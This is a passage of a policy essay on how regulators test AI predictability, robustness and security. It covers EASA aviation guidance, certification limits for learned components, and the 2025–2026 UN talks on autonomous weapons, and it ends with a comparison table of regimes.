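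In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that assists pilots or works in a team with them. Applicants define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the component should work, and test the component's stability under small changes and its robustness in adverse conditions. They also assess information security risks that could affect safety. Monitoring detects when the aircraft leaves the defined conditions. EASA's guidance comes closer to describing a validity envelope than the EU Act does, although engineers set the domain's boundaries, and conditions inside them may still cause unexpected errors.

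Delseny and colleagues explain why existing certification is poorly suited to machine learning. An inspector can trace the instructions in conventional software back to requirements, but a learned component gets its behaviour from data, and learning involves chance. The white paper considers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. It lists seven main challenges for certification, including probabilistic assessment, specifiability, explainability and verifiability, but does not include predictability among them.

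The required failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. In large aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe should be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three in the last section, showing this from failure-free operation alone would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore have to rely on redundancy and on knowledge of how each part fails, and they have less of that knowledge for learned components.

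### Autonomous weapons and the case for a ban

The EU AI Act excludes military systems. States instead discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. They make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to review the treaty that December, they agreed only to intensify their efforts, and the ICRC called this a missed opportunity to move towards binding rules.

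The ICRC's argument is about a weapon's effects, which can be unpredictable even when its software is not. A landmine, for example, works the same way every time, but the soldier who lays it can't know who will step on it. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where".

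The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to normal service. A weapon programmed to strike that bus could identify it correctly and still kill civilians after the soldiers have left. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike.

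### What a ban would have to specify

The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft would ban using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

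The draft doesn't use the word "predictability", but it is more precise about predictability than many technical definitions. It specifies that "those responsible for their use" should anticipate the effects of an attack. It also lists ways to make those effects easier to anticipate, such as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

Limiting the number of engagements means fewer chances of an error and fewer outcomes for the commander to foresee, though each strike is only as accurate as before. Another provision requires states to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.

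A predictable weapon can still cause terrible harm, so the draft separately prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. It also requires that effects can be both anticipated and limited.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already prohibits methods of combat whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. States that oppose new rules on autonomous weapons can argue that this is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and claimed that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Red Cross replies that existing law doesn't specify how much foresight a commander needs. A new rule would be most useful if it specified this.

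### How "predictability" left the text

In January 2026, some participants complained that the new draft left out agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that follows disarmament talks. The language returned in the draft report of July 2026, which required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep this requirement. It considered the requirement, together with the ban on unforeseeable effects, a practical way to apply the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

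The group's last session began on 31 August. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates disagreed more about how much predictability to require than about whether it mattered. The draft no longer included the word "adequately", and Australia and Singapore wanted to restore it or a similar word. The United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently", and pointed out that engineers widely use "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", but the terms have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine called the requirement common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable weapon.

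The word "adequately" is reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable. But "adequately predictable" means little unless the rule also says who must be able to predict the weapon's behavior and what error rate is acceptable. A manufacturer could meet the requirement with test-range results that are little help to a commander in a crowded town. Mexico made a related point when it asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

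The states reached consensus overnight on 5 September. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that the final text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Austria accepted the report but also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) describes the text as non-binding and notes that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines.

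The text keeps part of the idea without the word. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch also credits the text with affirming human control and restricting systems that can't comply with the law of war. But the text no longer includes the explicit property that a testing laboratory could have been told to measure.

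### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed to start negotiating rules. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

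The new mandate lets the expert group develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed to a resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Unpredictability therefore remains a proposed ground for prohibition that no treaty has adopted.

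The talks have focused less on security. The December 2025 draft calls for realistic simulations, which could reveal some weaknesses in robustness, but it has no provision on hacking or enemy deception. The principles that the same group agreed on in 2019 did mention safeguards against hacking and false data. The omission matters because an enemy has an incentive to make a weapon misread its surroundings, and a commander who doesn't know about the deception will still expect the weapon to behave as it did in tests.

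### Which regime tests which property

The table compares what each regime expressly requires. An entry of "no" means that the regime leaves the property to other rules. A company may have to follow several regimes at once.

| Regime | Predictability | Robustness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Indirectly: consistent performance, and instructions that list foreseeable problems | Yes | Yes |
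| NIST framework (voluntary) | Indirectly: documented knowledge limits | Yes, under "valid and reliable" | Yes, together with resilience |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Indirectly: defined operating conditions, with monitoring | Yes | Yes, where it affects safety |
| ISO 26262 | No | Only to malfunctioning parts | No |
| ISO 21448 | In part: a search for unknown hazardous situations | Yes, to conditions that expose a design's limits | No |
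| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons draft, December 2025 (not binding) | Yes: users must be able to anticipate the effects | In part: realistic simulations | No |
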